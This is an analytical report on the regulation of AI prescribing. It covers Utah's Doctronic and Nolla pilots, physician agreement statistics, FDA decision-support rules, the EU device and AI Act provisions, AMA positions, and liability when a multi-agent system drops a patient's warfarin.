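Physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. The 65 renewals matter more for safety than the 87 unnecessary escalations, because in phase two the AI would have sent them to a pharmacy without waiting for the information the physician wanted. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and delays the patient's medicine.

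Some reports give an agreement rate of 97% for renewals instead of 91%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second physician must have agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither physician supported.

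The 91% figure is the better measure of how often one physician would have approved the AI's decision. The 97% figure could not have been lower than 91%, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. If one had, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of all renewals.

The State of Utah's undated presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That comparison would be reassuring if two physicians had independently judged the same random sample of cases, but the second reviews described by Fierce Healthcare covered only disputed cases.

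The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who approved or questioned decisions the AI had already made, using the information it had gathered. Automation bias may therefore have raised the agreement rates. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which would be more convincing if its reviewers judged each request before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the results came from 250 requests, for example, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the true rate of agreement with those could be between about 86% and 94%.

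Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians thought it overly cautious. In its data sheet, Utah welcomes the caution and says it is not rushing to reduce it. The state has the better argument, because a system with a lower approval threshold would be a different system for safety purposes, and the cautious version's results would no longer apply to it.

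### What no serious events can prove

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. According to the page, an outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office believes the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

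Having no serious events in *n* cases is good news, but the 95% upper limit on their rate is still about 3/*n*. If each case has an independent chance *p* of a serious event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Cases with no serious event | The true rate could still be as high as |
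|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A perfect record in Doctronic's first 250 cases would still be compatible with a serious event rate as high as one in 83 renewals. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 1,200 serious events. The true rate is probably much lower, since most renewals of common drugs are harmless, but the pilot's record could not establish that. A perfect record through phases one and two would lower the upper limit to about one in 400.

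Even these limits depend on favourable assumptions. Doctronic says that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, and several renewals for one person provide less information than the same number for different people. The formula also assumes that someone detects every event. Doctronic has to report harm it learns of, but a patient who bleeds while taking apixaban may go to a hospital that never contacts the company. A record of a few months would also miss harms that develop slowly, as when someone stays on an outdated treatment for a year.

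The biggest limitation is that every renewal in phase one needed a physician's approval, so a perfect record in that phase reflects the AI and the physicians together. It cannot show what would have happened to patients if the AI had sent the renewals that physicians held back. When deciding on phase two, the state should review those renewals and assess what harm each could have caused.

### The medical board's request to stop

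On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a doctor has to look for side effects, new interactions and signs that the drug no longer works. It warned that patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years without that assessment.

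The state refused the next day. Officials noted in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and that the board's role is advisory. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggested changes. Doctronic gave a similar defence, citing physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

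The state refused an immediate suspension mainly because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason, since many ordinary renewals may not get such a review. But it does not answer the board's objection to automatic renewals, and it stops applying when phase two begins. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would then become episodic. In June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose automatic renewals without independent evidence of safety.

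The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The state has also invited the board to look at the pilot's data and to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

Critics also objected that Doctronic decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has had, but a doctor's record may also show falling kidney function, low blood pressure, a new pregnancy, or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers three options:

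- Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or giving the patient a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these, but a patient could decline both and give a reason.
- The rules would stay as they were.

The memo recommends the second option. It argues that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also points out that doctors and telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that Utah pharmacists may give emergency refills without the prescriber's approval.

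The memo acknowledges that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may already know their history, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Changes in blood tests and blood pressure also matter most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

Two of the memo's other arguments are weaker. One relies on the physician's review in phase one, which is temporary. The other is that a full record would add only modest protection because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes four drugs for which the same memo proposes laboratory checks. Doctronic would need current laboratory results on file before releasing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a recent blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

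I think these drug-specific rules are the best part of the memo. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would then have to see a physician at about 90 days, with further reviews twice a year. None of these requirements would apply to a patient who takes an allergy tablet. Matching the requirements to the danger of the drug protects the people most at risk without excluding everyone who lacks a regular doctor.

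The memo also recommends removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can itself cause dangerous ones. The state's presentation to the medical board lists the removal of one unnamed drug, stronger health-record requirements and clearer liability terms. Doctronic's terms of service had said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the Office wanted that clause deleted. TechTarget reports that Mello had criticised the contract as unclear about who is accountable when an AI error injures a patient.

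Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch, the latest status reported. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. The state said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### Nolla Health: new prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which an AI writes new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The company says no other state regulator has authorised this. Adults in Utah pay $4.99 a month, verify their identity, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, in 10 to 15 minutes. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that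 the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and that patients who need other drugs go to Nolla's clinicians. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve also go to a clinician.

A new prescription gives the AI more authority than a renewal, because no clinician has diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug. But the danger depends more on the drug than on whether the prescription is new. An unsuitable acne cream will usually do less harm than another 90 days of a blood thinner for someone who has started to bleed. The main risks in Nolla's pilot are probably mistaking another skin disease for acne and failing to ask about pregnancy, because doctors usually avoid prescribing some acne creams during pregnancy.

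ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's plan to loosen review. The table compares that plan with Doctronic's original agreement.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | Renewals of 192 listed drugs | New acne treatments applied to the skin |
| Review before the prescription is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, by two physicians independently |
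| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later review | 5% to 10% each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Standard for moving on | No figure given | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |

KSL's account differs slightly, with about 500 further patients in the second stage instead of a total of 500.

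The state seems to have learned from its dispute with the medical board. Members of the board helped develop Nolla's pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI, a problem the state had to correct in Doctronic's case. The 12-month test starts when the service becomes available, so delays before launch do not shorten it.

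The 95% standard is better than none, but how strict it is depends on how Nolla counts disagreements. Doctronic's renewals would fail it based on the first physician's reviews (91% agreement) but pass after a second physician looked at the disputed cases (97%). Two physicians review every Nolla case, so the strictest rule would count agreement only when both approve the AI's prescription. The sample is also small, so if the physicians agreed with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

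The requirement for no serious adverse events is even easier to meet by chance. Serious reactions to acne creams are rare, so 100 patients would probably have none even if the AI often chose the wrong cream. Nolla could learn more by adding difficult test cases, such as photographs of rosacea or a questionnaire that mentions a possible pregnancy, to the real ones and measuring how often the AI escalates them. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch, but he gave no error rates.

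Nolla's first stage had to last at least four weeks, so the AI could have begun issuing prescriptions directly on 2 November at the earliest. No results from the pilot appear to have been published. Fadul already hopes to extend the service to patients aged 13 and over, and sees promise in using it to treat influenza and urinary tract infections. Doctronic also wants to add drugs to its list, possibly including injectable ones for diabetes. Mello calls such expansion "scope creep", because an approved product may change without facing the same scrutiny again. Results from adults with acne would be weak evidence of how well the AI would treat a child with influenza, so a physician should again approve every prescription at first for each new group of patients or drugs.

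## Legal and professional rules on advice, devices and final authority

Utah let AI systems issue prescriptions by promising not to enforce some of its own rules. Without such a promise, an assistant that splits clinical roles among agents must comply with rules written for medical devices and licensed professionals. Which rules apply depends largely on whether the software advises a clinician or a patient, especially in the United States.

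An imagined product has a triage agent that rates urgency, a diagnosis agent that lists possible conditions and a pharmacy agent that checks medicines. The 74-year-old woman with the cough could use either of two versions. The first sends written recommendations to a clinician, who decides what to do, and the second gives its advice directly to the patient.

### The US exemption for advice to clinicians

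In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation of that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet all four of the statute's criteria to be exempt.

| Test | The product advising a clinician |
|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals | Passes if it works from text, but probably fails if it analyses a photograph of a rash |
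| It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline | Passes |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | A list of possible diagnoses passes, but a single triage level is harder to place |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and is not meant to be what they mainly rely on | Depends on what the clinician can see |

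The fourth test is the hardest for a team of agents to meet. If the screen shows only "clarithromycin approved, no interactions found", the clinician can't review that result without the list of medicines the pharmacy agent received, the interaction rules it applied and the conversation with the patient. An explanation from the pharmacy agent would not be enough, because it could be accurate about the list it received even if an earlier agent had dropped warfarin.

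The test also requires that the software be "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review, as quoted in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. A developer could plausibly meet this requirement by displaying the evidence clearly, without measuring whether clinicians read it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were free to check ChatGPT's flawed advice, but it still lowered their scores.

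The exemption applies to each software function separately, so one agent could be a device while another is not. Alerts about drug interactions can be exempt when they go to clinicians, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff. But separating an agent from the rest doesn't fully remove it from FDA oversight, because when a product mixes exempt and regulated functions, the statute lets the agency consider how the exempt ones affect the safety of the others. If the triage agent is a device and reads the output of an exempt diagnosis agent, the FDA could examine that handoff.

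### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance never specifically mentions AI. They found it unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

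The main change concerns software that recommends a single option, which the 2022 guidance generally treated as a device function. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This is less secure than an exemption because the FDA could change its policy without action by Congress. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many people wrongly take the change to permit any single recommendation. Covington points out that the new guidance also does not define "clinically appropriate".

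If the woman had pneumonia, more than one treatment would be reasonable, so a product that recommended only clarithromycin would have a weak claim to this discretion. This problem could arise even if its agents had considered the alternatives, because the orchestrator might merge their views into one answer. Showing the clinician any disagreement between agents would therefore also strengthen the product's legal position.

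Software that summarises records for a clinician may also fall outside device regulation, according to MedDeviceGuide, a website for device makers. An agent that writes the handoff note could therefore be exempt, even though an omission in that note can cause harm.

The treatment of urgent decisions is less clear. MedDeviceGuide reports that the 2022 guidance excluded time-critical software from the exemption and that the new version no longer lists urgency as a separate ground. Hardian Health calls the changes on time-critical software subtle. Urgency should still matter under the fourth test, because a nurse who has seconds to respond to a sepsis alert cannot review the basis for it. A triage agent that sorts requests for next week's appointments therefore has a stronger case for exemption than one used in an emergency department.

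### When the patient receives the advice

The second version of the product fails the third test because a patient is not a health care professional. The CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory", and the FDA says its existing digital health policies continue to apply to such software.

Under those policies, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and suggest when to see a doctor. The imagined product does much more if it reads the woman's record, decides that she has bronchitis and tells her which medicine to take. Its developer could seek FDA authorisation, or restrict the product to general information and send individual treatment decisions to a clinician. Amazon makes a similar distinction for Health AI. A disclaimer may not be enough,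 however, because the FDA can also consider a product's design and advertising when deciding what it is for.

The FDA regulates a subset of health AI (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026), while states license the people who diagnose and prescribe. FDA authorisation would therefore not give the pharmacy agent a licence to prescribe. Researchers interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, want Congress to pass a statute for clinical AI. They would accept federal law overriding state law only if it set a real national standard.

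### Later FDA plans for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests rating risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how much the software does (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The second scale runs from giving information without directing anyone, through directing an action and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting autonomously. A list of possible diagnoses would probably sit at the bottom of this scale, and Doctronic's renewals after phase one close to the top. Functions for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

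The paper also proposes competence tests loosely modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A developer would first run the device on standard benchmarks. It would then confirm the results with, for example, real patients' past records, actors playing patients, a prospective study, or shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside ordinary care without influencing it. Lenz reports that the FDA would evaluate the final device that users see. Testing a role-split team would therefore include testing the handoffs.

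The FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. This approach would work better for frequent, visible errors than for rare errors or harms that nobody reports to the developer.

None of this is a rule yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. *GenAI*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments on the FDA paper, with widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two scales but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access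 to useful tools. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. The FDA does not appear to have published any such guidance since, or to have issued specific rules for AI that prescribes.

### European device classes and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients, and there is no exemption like the US one for software whose reasoning a professional can review. In the Snitem case of 2017, decided under an earlier law, the EU's Court of Justice held that software was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The same pharmacy agent could therefore be exempt in the United States and regulated in the EU. The court also treated the modules of a program separately, so an appointment agent in the same product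 need not be a device.

Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the risk class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is normally class IIa, but it is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A triage agent that might miss sepsis would be class III on a literal reading of the rule. Under official guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the software's information determines what happens next, which can lower it. Either version of the imagined product would be at least class IIa, and an outside body has to assess any device in that class or above before it goes on sale.

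The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, and the product could count as one in two ways. The Act covers AI that is itself a medical device needing outside assessment, and it separately lists emergency healthcare patient triage among high-risk uses. The dates differ because of an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026:

- The duties for listed uses, including emergency triage, start on 2 December 2027.
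- The duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

Developers of the diagnosis and pharmacy agents would therefore normally have until August 2028 to comply. A triage agent for emergency patients could fall into both groups, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date. It is less certain whether remote triage of ordinary coughs counts as emergency triage, although it is partly meant to identify patients who need an emergency department. The later date could also matter much less, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules so that most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

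Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a recommendation, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements support showing doctors the source evidence in the clinician version and letting them refuse advice without penalty.

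The Act does not require a clinician to approve every case. It requires two people to verify matches from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, but has no such rule for triage. The patient version could therefore comply through monitoring and escalation, if those make oversight effective. A regulator might ask for evidence that they do, such as how often reviewers catch planted errors, but the Act sets no minimum rate.

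### The American Medical Association's two frameworks

Professional bodies have been more definite about the doctor's role. In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* project. It names five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgement. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that physicians "have to be in the loop".

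The October framework covers AI agents and, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, poses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. The two frameworks are compatible if AI earns authority over particular tasks while physicians keep overall responsibility. For example, a pharmacy agent might be allowed to renew an allergy tablet but only to advise on warfarin. AI's authority would still be limited, because AMA policy is that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*).

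A regulator needs a threshold to apply the principle. Utah set one for Nolla but not for Doctronic. Evidence can also go out of date when a developer replaces the underlying model. In June, the AMA called for audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review care, including audits after significant changes to a model. Audits after such changes would also make sense for an agent granted authority over prescriptions based on evidence.

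### The case against compulsory sign-off

Two days before the AMA's August framework became public, *JAMA* published an essay arguing nearly the opposite. Former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. According to Owens, they conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, and that keeping humans in the loop may worsen outcomes. They also expect doctors who rely on AI to lose some of their skills, which would make them weaker reviewers.

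Whyte replied that medicine is an art and that performing a diagnostic test is not practicing it. He fairly describes what many patients want from a doctor, but he doesn't answer the claim about outcomes. A better reply is that most comparisons between AI and doctors use written cases.

The argument about access to care is stronger. A clinic in an area short of doctors may not find enough reviewers to check every case carefully, so some patients would wait or go without care. If the clinic rushes the reviews instead, the reviewer's signature gives patients little protection, and the reviewer may be blamed if something goes wrong.

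Compulsory sign-off can have benefits besides catching errors. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. But a service could require periodic appointments without having a doctor approve every renewal. The case against sign-off is strongest for low-risk, repetitive decisions in which the clinician would have no information that the software lacks. It is much weaker for a patient like the woman with the cough.

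### Who is liable when every check fails

Suppose that in the first version of the product, the diagnosis agent proposes clarithromycin for the woman's pneumonia. A handoff omits that she takes warfarin, so the pharmacy agent approves the drug. A clinician reads the summary and signs the prescription, and she has a serious bleed.

An injured patient cannot sue an agent, only the people and companies behind the software. The pharmacy agent's approval therefore does not make it responsible as a human pharmacist would be. If one company built all the agents, dividing the work among them may make little difference to the patient's claim against that company. If different companies supplied the agents, each could blame another's handoff.

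| Possible defendant | Argument against them | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | A careful clinician would have asked about other medicines | The summary looked complete and hid the omission |
| Clinic or telemedicine service | It chose the product, set the caseload and employed the clinician | It chose a reputable product, and the clinician made the decision |
| Developer of the team | Proper testing would have revealed the faulty handoff | The contract leaves final decisions to clinicians |
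| Supplier of the underlying model | The model dropped essential information | The developer chose how to use a general-purpose model |

US clinicians generally have to act as a reasonably careful colleague would, even when they use software. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The law is much less clear about when a clinician is negligent for relying on AI or for ignoring it. Courts also differ on whether software is a product, which matters because a patient injured by a defective product may not have to prove that its maker was negligent.

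A developer's contract could decide whether it is liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is one case in one state, and later cases may differ. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. He says accountability depends on factors including how responsibility is divided among several builders and how difficult it is to prove fault inside an opaque model.

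The FDA's fourth test may strengthen the developer's defence. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must design the product so that clinicians can review its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. After an injury, the developer can cite that design as evidence that the clinician should have caught the mistake. The clinician could answer that review was impossible because the product never displayed the missing medicine. How courts would treat that argument is uncertain.

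The AMA wants companies to bear more of the liability for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which may require a customer to cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit. In November, the AMA called for laws that would protect physicians who use an AI product as intended, require AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and hold organisations responsible for harm from products they make doctors use.

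The AMA, which represents physicians, insists that they remain central to care but also wants them protected from liability when they follow a faulty product. These positions are in tension because a complete shield would reduce physicians' incentive to review carefully. But holding a doctor fully responsible for an omission they could not have seen would not make patients safer either. If liability depended on what the reviewer could see and how much time the employer allowed, each party would have a reason to fix the part it controls. No US law yet divides responsibility for a team of agents in that way.

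If the second version gives the woman the same bad advice directly, no clinician has signed anything, and the company is the obvious defendant. It might argue that its terms of service disclaim liability, or that she failed to mention warfarin. Utah barred Nolla from using its terms to escape liability, but did so through an agreement with that one company.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. A court may presume a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. More than one company can be liable for the same harm. National law still determines whether the clinician was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

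In either jurisdiction, the outcome may depend on whether anyone can show where the warfarin was omitted. A log of each agent's inputs and outputs, and of the screen the clinician saw, could provide that evidence. If the service kept only the final summary, the woman and the clinician might be unable to prove that the omission began in the software.
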